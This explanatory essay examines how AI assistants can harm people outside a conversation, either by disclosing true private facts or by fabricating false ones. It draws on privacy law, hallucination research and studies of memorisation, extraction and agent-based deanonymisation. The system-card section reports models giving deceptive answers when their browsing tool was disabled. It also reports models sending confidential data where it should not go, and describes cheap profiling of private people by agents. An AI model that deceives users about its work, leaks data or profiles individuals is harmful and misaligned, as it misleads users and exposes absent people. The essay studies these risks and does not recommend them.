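# Invented Depictions and True Disclosures: How AI Assistants Should Treat People Outside the Conversation

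## The terms and six example requests

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, and many assistants can also make pictures, sound and video. People use assistants to draft letters, look things up and write stories, often about somebody else, such as a landlord, a former husband, a politician or a child's teacher. An assistant can hurt that person by revealing something true that they had kept private, or by producing something false about them. The companies that build assistants write rules about what their models may say and depict. It is hard to decide whether those rules should treat the two harms differently, partly because the two are not always easy to tell apart.

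### Who takes part in a conversation

Three parties shape an ordinary exchange with an assistant. A company trains the model and sets its basic rules. A developer, which some companies call an operator, builds a product on the model, such as a homework app. A user types the requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the maker of ChatGPT thinks its models should behave, ranks the instructions from these parties. Fixed "root" rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. Other material has no authority, including the output of tools such as a web browser and any text that a user quotes.

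Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides people similarly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reserve the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic, operators and users. The model should also weigh other people's interests, but it doesn't take orders from them.

An absent third party is a real, identifiable person whom a conversation concerns but who takes no part in it and gives the model no instructions. She is worse off than, say, the other side in a negotiation that an assistant is translating, who can at least read the output and complain. She does not know that the conversation is happening, so she cannot object to it or correct its mistakes. Nobody asks for her consent, and the user cannot give it for her. *Expanding the paradigm* (Zeide, 2025) describes the same helplessness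 at the training stage, where people often do not know that companies train models on their data and cannot manage what happens to the data afterwards.

Even her own written words help her little. Suppose a user pastes in a letter in which she begs the reader to keep its contents secret. Her plea is quoted text, which has no authority as an instruction in OpenAI's ranking, though a model could still read it as evidence of what she wants. The model also cannot see what happens after it answers, so it will not find out if somebody forwards the answer to her employer. OpenAI says that when a developer's application sits between the assistant and any user, the assistant cannot know whether a separate user exists, or what that user sees and does.

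### Disclosure and fabrication

Disclosure is output that conveys a true, non-public fact about a real person to someone who should not have it. The last condition is hard to apply because the same sentence can be proper to give to one person and dangerous to give to another. For example, a plumber on his way to a job at a woman's home needs her address, but a man whom a court has ordered to stay away from her must not get it.

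It makes sense to judge whether a fact is "non-public" by how easily people can get at it in practice, and to give less weight to whether a record exists. An address, for example, may be listed in a land register that anyone can visit but few people do. The law professor Daniel Solove has long objected to the idea that a fact stops being private once it is exposed anywhere. In support, *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) cites a US Supreme Court decision on criminal records, in which the Court saw "a vast difference" between papers scattered over courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. An assistant that searches the web can produce such a summary in seconds.

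Fabrication is output that depicts a real person as doing, saying or being something untrue, in text, image, audio or video. This includes cartoons and jokes, because a depiction need not assert that something is true. Disclosure is wrong by definition, since the recipient should not have the fact, but fabrication can be harmless. For example, a birthday poem that sends somebody's grandfather to the moon is a fabrication, and he may well like it.

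Fabrication is a broad term, so it helps to ask whether the user wanted the falsehood and whether the intended audience would take it as a claim about the world or as invention. The answers give four combinations.

| | Presented as fact | Marked as fiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody asked for it** | A hallucination: the model states an untruth about someone in reply to an honest question | The user wants a villain for a story and the model supplies a real neighbour |
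| **The user asked for it** | A forged news report or a doctored photograph that passes as real | A satire or a comic story |

Everything in the lower row is a requested invention. OpenAI's document makes a similar distinction in its list of the risks of its models. It classes "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an execution error, in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. Harm that comes from following the user's instructions is a separate category.

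Which column a request belongs in depends on the audience, which may not include the user. Someone who asks for a forged news report knows it is forged, but its readers won't. A user may also write a parody for friends who will get the joke, and a stranger may then crop out the word "parody" and post the rest. The definition uses the audience the user had in mind, which the model often has to guess.

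### Six requests about one teacher

The following requests concern an invented woman in her forties who teaches at a secondary school. She is a private person, meaning that she has no public role. A public figure holds an office or has fame that makes part of their life a public matter. In each request, the user treats the teacher as real and gives her full name and school, so it is clear whom the user means.

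1. A user asks for her home address.
2. A user pastes in a letter that states her medical diagnosis and asks for a summary.
3. A user asks "who is she?", and the model answers that she has a conviction for theft. She has none.
4. A user asks for a realistic news report of her arrest. The arrest never happened.
5. A user asks for a comic story in which she is an incompetent spy.
6. A user asks for a sexual story about her, marked as fiction.

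Request 1 leads to a disclosure if the model gives the right address to someone who should not have it, and to a fabrication if the model makes an address up. The wording of a request therefore does not determine which harm will follow. Request 2 is harder to classify because the user already has the letter, and a summary tells them only what they could read themselves. Whether the summary discloses anything improperly depends on how the user got the letter and who else will see the summary. The user may be the woman's sister, who is arranging her care, or a pupil's father who took the letter from her desk and wants a version for the other parents.

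The theft conviction in request 3 is a hallucination. The arrest report in request 4 is a requested invention presented as fact. The spy story and the sexual story both fall into the remaining cell of the lower row, because the user asked for an invention and the audience will know it is one. Few people would call the two stories equivalent, so sorting fabrications by whether the user asked for them and whether the audience will believe them leaves something out.

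### Solove's taxonomy

An older scheme from privacy law supplies some of what is missing. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted American privacy lawsuits into four kinds: intrusion on someone's seclusion, public disclosure of embarrassing private facts, publicity that puts a person in a false light, and appropriation of her name or likeness (her recognisable face, body or voice). Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, objected that Prosser had looked only at lawsuits for damages and had written before computers created many new harms. Solove instead sorted the activities that cause problems into sixteen types, in four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. Disclosure, exposure, appropriation and distortion are four of the seven types in the dissemination group.

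Enterprivacy Consulting Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a one-page chart based on the article, defines disclosure as revealing truthful information that affects a person's security or the way others judge her character. Its example is a government agency that gives a stalker an address, which leads to a murder. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary by a British digital-rights organisation, describes the harm of disclosure only as damage to reputation. The chart's broader definition suits request 1 better, since nobody thinks less of the teacher for living in a particular street.

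Exposure is revealing physical and emotional attributes that people learn to hide, such as nudity, grief and bodily functions. It humiliates the victim without necessarily showing anything about their character. Appropriation is using someone's identity for another person's purposes. Distortion is using false or misleading information to manipulate how others perceive and judge a person.

Under Solove's categories, the conviction and the arrest report are distortion. The diagnosis falls under disclosure, or under breach of confidentiality if someone she trusted passed the letter on, because Open Rights Group identifies the betrayal as the harm in such a breach. The spy story uses her identity for humor, which is mild appropriation. The sexual story also uses her identity, but it comes close to exposure because it displays her body and sexual life, even though nothing in it is true. These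 categories therefore distinguish the two stories, which the table could not do.

The terms do not indicate how serious each harm is. Soon after the article appeared, Bartow's *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* criticized it for not conveying the harms of privacy invasions compellingly enough, and the criticism is fair. Calling request 6 a kind of exposure does not explain why exposure should weigh more than a bad joke.

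The scheme also doesn't decide whether true and false statements deserve the same rules, although it classes both as privacy problems. Solove denies that the sixteen problems share any common element. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, on which the things we call games have overlapping features but none common to them all, and he warns against mistaking similarity for sameness. His critics María Angel and Ryan Calo think the resulting category is too broad. They fear that a sceptical court could devalue a harm by "painting it with the privacy brush" and so lose sight of the value at stake. In the teacher's case, for example, treating her invented conviction as a privacy problem may make its falsity seem incidental.

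Solove answers that the harm comes from narrow definitions. He points to *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit agency had falsely labelled people as terrorists and the US Supreme Court rejected the claims of those whose reports the agency had not yet sent to anyone. He and Danielle Citron had argued that false records also injure people, through lost loans, lost jobs and distress. He adds that he cannot think of a case in which too broad an idea of privacy led to less protection. That is a good answer about courts, but an overly broad rule for an assistant would also stop people from writing harmless stories about their friends.

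In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to AI. They coded 321 incidents, nearly all tagged as privacy issues in a database run by journalism professionals, and allowed each incident more than one label. Disclosure appeared in 45 incidents, distortion in 20 and exposure in 17. Exclusion, Solove's term for giving people no notice of how others use their data and no say in it, appeared in 149. That term fits the position of the absent third party. The collection stops in August 2023 and depends on what reporters chose to cover, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each harm is now.

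Their decision to code appropriation and distortion as one category matters more here than the totals. They merged the two because appropriation never appeared in the incidents without distortion, but they granted that the two could occur separately in theory. The spy story is an example, since it uses the teacher's identity without misleading anyone.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the teacher and asks whether she is pregnant. The model has only the picture to go on and says yes. She is pregnant, and she has told no one. By the definition this is a disclosure, because the output conveys a true, non-public fact, however the model arrived at it. If she were not pregnant, the same answer would be a fabrication. Lee and colleagues count such inferences among disclosure risks; in 14 of their 45 disclosure incidents, a model inferred personal information that people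 had not revealed. The case is troublesome because neither the model nor the user can tell, when the answer appears, which of the two harms it is. If different rules governed the two harms, the model would have to choose a rule without knowing whether she is pregnant.

A novel can also disclose a real secret. Suppose a user asks for a chapter about a teacher whom any colleague would recognise, and tells the model to include the affair she had ten years ago. The dialogue is invented but the affair is real, so the chapter is a fabrication and, for readers who can pick out the true part, also a disclosure. Those readers know not to believe everything in a novel, but they can still believe some of it. Since one output can be both, one has to apply the two terms to each statement in it separately.

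When a user asks for the teacher's telephone number, the model produces a plausible string of digits that belongs to a retired man two towns away. The answer is a fabrication about the teacher but does her little harm, while the man gets the calls. It is hard to say that the model disclosed anything about him, since the user learns neither his name nor any fact about him, and it would be a stretch to say that the answer depicts him as somebody he is not. His complaint is closer to what Solove calls intrusion, the disturbance of a person's peace. A number that the model had picked up from real messages would look the same to the user. Lee and colleagues mention Lee Luda, a chatbot that gave out the names, nicknames and home addresses of people whose conversations had been used to train it.

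In the last case, a user gives an app a photograph of the teacher at the school sports day, and the app returns one in which she is naked. The result is a fabrication, because the app has no record of what is under her clothes and draws a plausible body. Lee and colleagues nonetheless classify "undressing" software as exposure, together with a tool that sharpens censored pictures of genitals. The comparison is imperfect because a censored picture hides a real body, so an accurate reconstruction would come closer to disclosure, whereas the sports-day photograph contains no hidden body to recover.

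Still, there are reasons to file it this way. A streamer whose face appeared in deepfake pornography in 2023 protested at "being seen 'naked' against your will", and the quotation marks around "naked" suggest she knew the body was not hers. Zeide writes of systems that insert real faces into fabricated scenes. Even more of the teacher's picture is real, since the face and stance are hers and the playing field exists. A caption reading "fake" would correct what viewers believe about her, but they would still be looking at the picture.

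## How models reveal or invent facts about people

When an assistant gives a stranger the teacher's correct address, the address may have come from the model's training data, a web search, or an email or stored memory that the user let the assistant access. The model can also sometimes infer a fact from other clues. If none of these supplies the address, the model may invent one, and the stranger cannot tell from the address alone whether it was invented.

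### Memorised text

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The model can then repeat some passages word for word, even though it keeps no library of documents. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that ChatGPT, a commercial product, emitted passages of its training data, some of which contained personal information.

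In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often smaller models repeat personal information from their training data. They collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They gave each model the words before each item in its original document and let it continue with the most probable text. A model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. Longer training also raised the share.

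The test probably overstates what an ordinary question would extract, because someone who asks for a phone number does not have the exact words that preceded it on an old web page. But commercial models are much larger than Pythia, and larger models memorised more. Companies try to counter this by cleaning the data. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its leading models, mentions filtering to reduce personal information.

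Later training can undo some of the protection. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of text, usually to adapt it to a task. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that it can revive personal data the model had memorised earlier. The experiments use real addresses from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and pair each one with a name derived from it, such as "Alice Smith" for an address that begins "alice.smith". Anyone who knows the company's address format could guess that address, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. The study adds control versions to separate recall of a particular address from knowledge of the pattern.

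A model usually retains loose associations about a person rather than exact text. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes these as statistical associations between a subject, a property and a value, such as a name, "birthplace" and a town. Models often blur rarely mentioned people into groups, which limits how well they can reconstruct details unique to one person. If the teacher appears only in an old school newsletter, the model probably associates her name with what is typical of teachers, although it could still have memorized her phone number exactly.

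### Search and aggregation

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated too much on memorised text. They worry more about agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, such as web searches, without a person directing each one. They built an agent that typically starts with only a full name and an affiliation and collects what it can find in public sources. It profiled each person in under ten minutes for less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were right.

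They group the facts such an agent finds by how much work the model does. Some facts, such as an email address, appear directly on a page. The model can infer others from a single page, and others only by combining several pages. In one of their examples, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out, and a separate post about food near campus shows the student's region. The agent can then find the name in the conference's public list of accepted papers. Deleting a post may come too late, since Chen and colleagues found that AI search tools often kept showing profiles built from posts their authors had removed.

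In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links from descriptions of their posts, and asked an agent to identify them. It correctly identified 226 (67%), at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The researchers expect most anonymous users to be harder to find, because people who link their accounts are not hiding. In a test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not fully verify them.

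A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would have needed hours. When the US Supreme Court contrasted scattered papers with a computerised summary, someone still had to spend time compiling the summary. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the "practical obscurity" created by this effort no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

The agent also named the wrong person 25 times in the Hacker News test. If the accounts had been truly anonymous, each error would have attributed a stranger's opinions and career to an unrelated person. An attempt to reveal one person's identity can therefore produce false claims about someone else.

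The teacher would have trouble finding out what assistants say about her. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined which individuals search-connected models name in their answers. When a model had named someone, repeating the question typically produced the name again only 5% of the time. She could ask the same question a dozen times without seeing her name, and her employer could still get an answer that includes it.

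### Files, memory and inference

Many assistants can read a user's email, calendar and documents, and remember earlier conversations. Suppose the teacher's sister connects her mailbox, which contains the letter with the diagnosis, and asks the assistant to tell the school that the teacher will be away. The assistant needs the dates from the letter, but it could easily include the diagnosis in its message too.

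OpenAI tests for this kind of mistake in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make errors likely. GPT-6 Astra sent data where it should not go at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models had a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval, the rate was 4.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the policy helped only the older model. These figures cover any confidential data, including data that isn't about a particular person.

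An agent can also reveal private information without writing it to anyone. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that private context, such as the conversation history, shapes which web pages an agent opens, and outside websites may observe those visits. If the sister's assistant looks up a rare disease and then the teacher's school, those visits could reveal something private. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a partial defence. Once the assistant has drawn on a connected source such as a mailbox, it browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry the private material out.

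Models can also infer facts that nobody has written down. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text, and that anonymising the text did not reliably prevent it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" (a bra size), and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a model infers that the blogger is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns at many junctions. The inference is likely but not certain to be right, since the blogger could be a man who was shopping for his wife.

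### Why models invent facts about people

In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute such answers to the two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text and becomes a base model. One could use the base model to sort true statements from false ones by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting this way. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday has no basis for preferring the true date to the 364 false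 ones.

From this they derive a lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training text, and s is the share of those statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the text. E is the number of wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, which is how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The limit holds with a probability of at least 99%.

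If a model is trained on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then s, the share that appear once, is 20%. Alan Turing used this share to estimate the chance that the next sample will be something new. About 20% of further birthday questions will therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it guesses on those, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, for an overall error rate of just under 20%.

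The formula subtracts half a percentage point for the second term and 1.5 points for the third, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements, this minimum falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand, the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

The number of people who appear once in a model's training data indicates roughly how many do not appear at all. The model may well remember a single mention, so it does not necessarily get those people wrong. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but most private people's birthdays never appear in public text, so a model can only guess at them.

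The theorem assumes that every answer is drawn at random from equally likely possibilities, which fits birthdays but not criminal records. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the teacher has a conviction, has only one wrong answer, so the second term becomes 2 and the limit rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues cover such questions with other theorems, but the 20% figure does not apply to them.

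Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 paper's basic bound becomes uninformative for a very large body of text without a further assumption about probabilities. In the 2025 version, the corrections shrink as the text grows, but this requires the assumption about random answers.

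Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never invents a birthday. But it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it gives that answer far more often than its training text would suggest.

Companies try to produce some of this restraint in the second stage, post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests undermine this effort. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday would score higher on average, at 1/365 of a point, than admitting ignorance.

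"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and a blind guess loses almost nine on average. The paper says the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but considers this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. This is a serious limitation when the answer concerns a person, because a test with a single threshold deducts as many points for a wrong birthday as for an invented criminal conviction.

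### How often models get people wrong

OpenAI has used PersonQA, a set of questions about people and publicly available facts about them, as a test. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini compared those models with the older o1 (OpenAI, 2025).

| | Correct answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 47% | 16% |
| **o3** | 59% | 33% |
| **o4-mini** | 36% | 48% |

The newer and more capable o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders can't check how well known the people it asks about are.

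The closest later figures come from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which includes a test that asks models for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to divide each biography into separate claims and check them on the web, so o3 was checking its own claims as well as those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking. When the models had no web access while writing, the test found errors in 24.2% of o3's claims and 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's. The improvement is large, but these rates cannot be compared with PersonQA's, which count whole questions rather than separate claims.

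The hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, the test depends on users noticing errors. A user who asks who the teacher is may have no reason to doubt the theft conviction, and the teacher, who would recognise the mistake, never sees the answer. Errors about private people are therefore likely to be rare in these conversations, even if they are common in practice.

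### Can a model tell recall from invention?

There is good evidence that models contain some signal of whether they recognise a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a simplified copy of it out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to concepts people can understand, and traced how the features influenced each other.

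Researchers made up a sportsman called Michael Batkin. When they had the model continue a sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "pickleball". When they put this to the assistant as a question, the reply was an apology for finding no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent a known person suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially switched on the known-person features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

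This mechanism can misfire. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-person features, although the model apparently had no paper of his to recall. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

The signal therefore seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, so the model can answer a question about a familiar name even when it lacks the information. A private person with an unusual name is fairly well protected. The teacher might not be if she shares her name with a singer, or if a newspaper once wrote about her.

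*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar signals found by another method, which makes the account more credible. Still, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they published the successes. They also had to change the features very strongly to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

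A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the information to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examines such cases. Its experiments provoke these errors by changing the wording, for instance to make the user sound hesitant. A model that says something false about the teacher may therefore still have the correct information.

A model's probabilities offer another way to separate recall from guesswork. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after the later training that made it an assistant. Asking the same question several times can also help. If the model gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two are wrong, but repeated questions won't expose an error the model makes every time.

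The most encouraging evidence comes from a test of short factual questions on many subjects, taken without web access. According to OpenAI, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model left about half the questions unanswered but got almost as many right as the older one, which would be very unlikely if it had declined at random. A model can evidently learn to hold back many of its guesses, though this one still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

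Web search reduces errors further, at least for famous people. OpenAI found that browsing cut the share of wrong claims in the biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Users can also check the cited pages. But in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, OpenAI still judged 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims incorrect. A page about someone with the same name can also look just as authoritative as one about the right person.

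Users cannot assume that a model has searched. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. Search reduces the number of false things an assistant says about someone outside the conversation, but it also finds true things about them that the model had never memorised.

### What a rule about truth would require

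*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even one that "might accidentally be correct". This makes sense in a study of how models work, because lucky and unlucky guesses come from the same process. But whether a guess is a disclosure or a fabrication depends on whether it is true. If a model guesses the teacher's birthday at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of disclosing the date and a 364 in 365 chance of fabricating one, and inspecting the model's workings would not show which had happened.

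A company that wanted its model to treat true and false statements about private people differently would need someone to label the training examples as true or false. A labeler can look up facts about a footballer, but to check statements about a teacher's address or medical history, the company would have to hold her real records. It could instead use invented people with invented records, but what the model learned might not carry over to real people.

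A model can often respond appropriately without determining whether it would recall a fact or invent one. If a stranger asks where the teacher lives, the model can decline in either case, because it should not reveal her real address and an invented one may send the stranger to somebody else's door. A question about a government minister's criminal record does require the distinction, because the public should be told about a real record and must not be told about an invented one. The distinction is also easiest to check in this case, since many pages discuss the minister and a search will find them.

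The problem arises less often with requested inventions. When a user asks for a report of an arrest that never happened, the request makes clear that the content is untrue. The exception is a request that mixes truth with invention, such as the chapter about the teacher's old affair, where only the user's word indicates which parts are real.

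## Privacy law and true private facts

A model often cannot distinguish recalling a fact about someone from inventing one, so a single rule for both would be easier to follow. American privacy law, at least in its oldest form, offers such a rule. It held that a true account of someone's private life can wrong that person as much as a false one.

### Warren and Brandeis

American privacy law developed from *The Right to Privacy*, an 1890 article by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Courts already stopped some people from publishing letters and pictures, but they usually relied on a contract or a relationship of trust. In 1888, an English court forbade a photographer to sell copies of a customer's portrait. Her lawyer conceded that if someone had photographed her secretly, there would have been no contract or trust to break. New cameras had made such pictures easy to take,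 so Warren and Brandeis argued for a right that would apply to strangers too. Someone outside a conversation with an AI assistant needs this kind of right because she has no agreement with the user and often none with the company.

Warren and Brandeis wrote in "The Right to Privacy" that truth is no defence to an invasion of privacy. Someone whose reputation has suffered can sue for libel or slander, but the right to privacy lets her stop others from depicting her private life "at all", accurately or not. They also objected to descriptions of a woman's body and actions "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination", a phrase that fits the sexual story in request 6 fairly well.

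Such a broad right would leave people with little to say about each other, so Warren and Brandeis excluded matters of public interest and facts that the person has published or agreed to publish. They also allowed people to reveal private matters in the conduct of their own affairs. This exception matters for assistants because a tenant who wants help answering her landlord has to describe the landlord. Whether a fact is private can also depend on the person. Warren and Brandeis thought it wrong to publish that a "modest and retiring" man has a speech impediment, but acceptable to publish it about a candidate for Congress.

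### Public disclosure of private facts

Prosser divided this general right into four privacy torts, or grounds for a civil claim. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarizes American case law, included all four in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). The *Restatement* is not binding by itself, but state courts often adopt it. Kentucky's Supreme Court did so in 1981, according to a decision in Open Casebook's *Invasion of Privacy*.

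Section 652D of the Restatement covers true private facts. The plaintiff must show that the defendant gave publicity to a matter concerning her private life, that the matter would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", and that it is "not of legitimate concern to the public". The teacher's diagnosis would probably meet the last two conditions, but publicity is harder to prove.

The American Law Institute defines publicity as telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person, or even a small group, is not enough. Defamation law, by contrast, counts any communication to a third person. Oddly, this means the teacher has no claim under section 652D if an assistant tells one stranger about her real illness, but if the illness is invented, telling one stranger satisfies this one requirement of a defamation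 suit.

Courts have not set a minimum number of people who must receive information for it to count as publicized. An Arizona legal guide, vLex's *§ 6.5.4.4.2 Publicity*, reports that fifteen to seventeen people may be enough for a false-light claim if they could spread the information further. In the California case *Kinsey v. Macur*, a woman who sent letters about a former lover argued that "perhaps twenty" recipients were too few, and the appeals court rejected her argument.

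The teacher would struggle to prove that the assistant's answer had reached, or was sure to reach, the public. An assistant is arguably more like a reference book than a private letter, since anyone who asks about her might get the same answer. But few people will ask about a private person, and search-connected models often don't give the same name again when someone repeats the question. A user who posts the answer online is a more likely defendant.

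Intrusion does not require publicity. The American Law Institute's examples include opening someone's private mail and examining her bank account. A user who sent an agent into the teacher's mailbox could therefore be liable even if the agent passed nothing on. An agent that compiles a profile from public web pages probably doesn't intrude, although the profile may be more useful to a stalker than any single letter.

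### Truth and free speech

The disclosure tort also conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a newspaper that had printed the full name of a woman who had reported a rape. A trainee had copied the name from a report that the sheriff's department left in its pressroom. Florida law prohibited publishing such names in the mass media. After the article appeared, a man telephoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape the woman again. The woman moved and sought police protection. A jury awarded her $100,000.

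The Court overturned the award. It held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to further an interest "of the highest order". It judged significance by the article's general subject, a violent crime, so the victim did not have to be a public figure. The Court gave weight to the government's own release of the name. It also objected that Florida punished the mass media while leaving people free to spread the name by other means.

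The Court refused to hold that the Constitution always protects true statements, and some prohibitions on publishing them survive its test. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a journalist had lawfully obtained an official's exact home address and that it bore on a matter of public concern. The court still upheld a state law that stopped him from republishing the address, because the law protects certain officials and their families from reprisals. The teacher holds no such office, so this law would not protect her.

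Legal scholars differ on what to do about the tort's weakness. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Mixed Legacy*, describe a "chorus of opinion" that the privacy torts have been ineffective, especially against the modern trade in personal information. *The Limits of Tort Privacy* accepts that free speech should defeat the disclosure tort "virtually all of the time" and turns to other tools, such as confidentiality law. A duty of confidence would bind the teacher's doctor, and perhaps her sister. It is harder to apply to a pupil's father who took the letter from her desk, because she never trusted him with it. Warren and Brandeis rejected confidentiality as a complete solution for much the same reason.

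The First Amendment cases limit what governments and courts may punish, so a company may train its model to withhold a name that a newspaper has a right to print. The cases are still useful to a company writing rules for its model because they show that a rule against revealing private facts can suppress information about crime and government.

### False light

False light is the only one of Prosser's four torts that deals directly with untruth. Under section 652E of the Restatement, the defendant must have given publicity to a matter that places the plaintiff in a false light, and the false impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The defendant must also have known that the impression was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

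The requirement of knowledge or recklessness follows the Supreme Court's decision in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). In 1952 escaped convicts held the Hill family hostage in their home and released them unharmed. A later play, partly inspired by such events, showed convicts beating and abusing a family. *Life* magazine presented the play as a re-enactment of what had happened to the Hills. The Court set aside the family's award because the jury had not been required to find that the magazine knew its account was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

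The case shows what false light adds to defamation law, which protects reputation. The article did not harm the Hills' reputation and, if anything, made them look heroic. They objected because it described a violent ordeal they had never suffered. An assistant could do something similar to the teacher by falsely stating in a widely read article that she had survived a kidnapping.

Some state courts nevertheless reject the false light tort. The highest courts of Texas, in *Cain v. Hearst Corp.* (1994), and Florida, in *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), found that it largely duplicates defamation. They feared that plaintiffs would use it to avoid defamation law's safeguards for speech, and that speakers would not know which seemingly inoffensive errors a jury might find "highly offensive". Osorio, in the *NYU Annual Survey of American Law*, describes "near constant assault from scholars" on the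 tort.

Minnesota's Supreme Court went furthest in separating true from false. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), a case about a nude photograph of two women that shop staff had allegedly circulated, it refused to recognise false light but recognised the other three privacy torts. In Minnesota, the teacher would therefore have to sue for defamation over a false story, but could sue under privacy law over a true one. Judges can apply this division because they hear evidence about what is true before they decide, whereas a model has to answer without such evidence.

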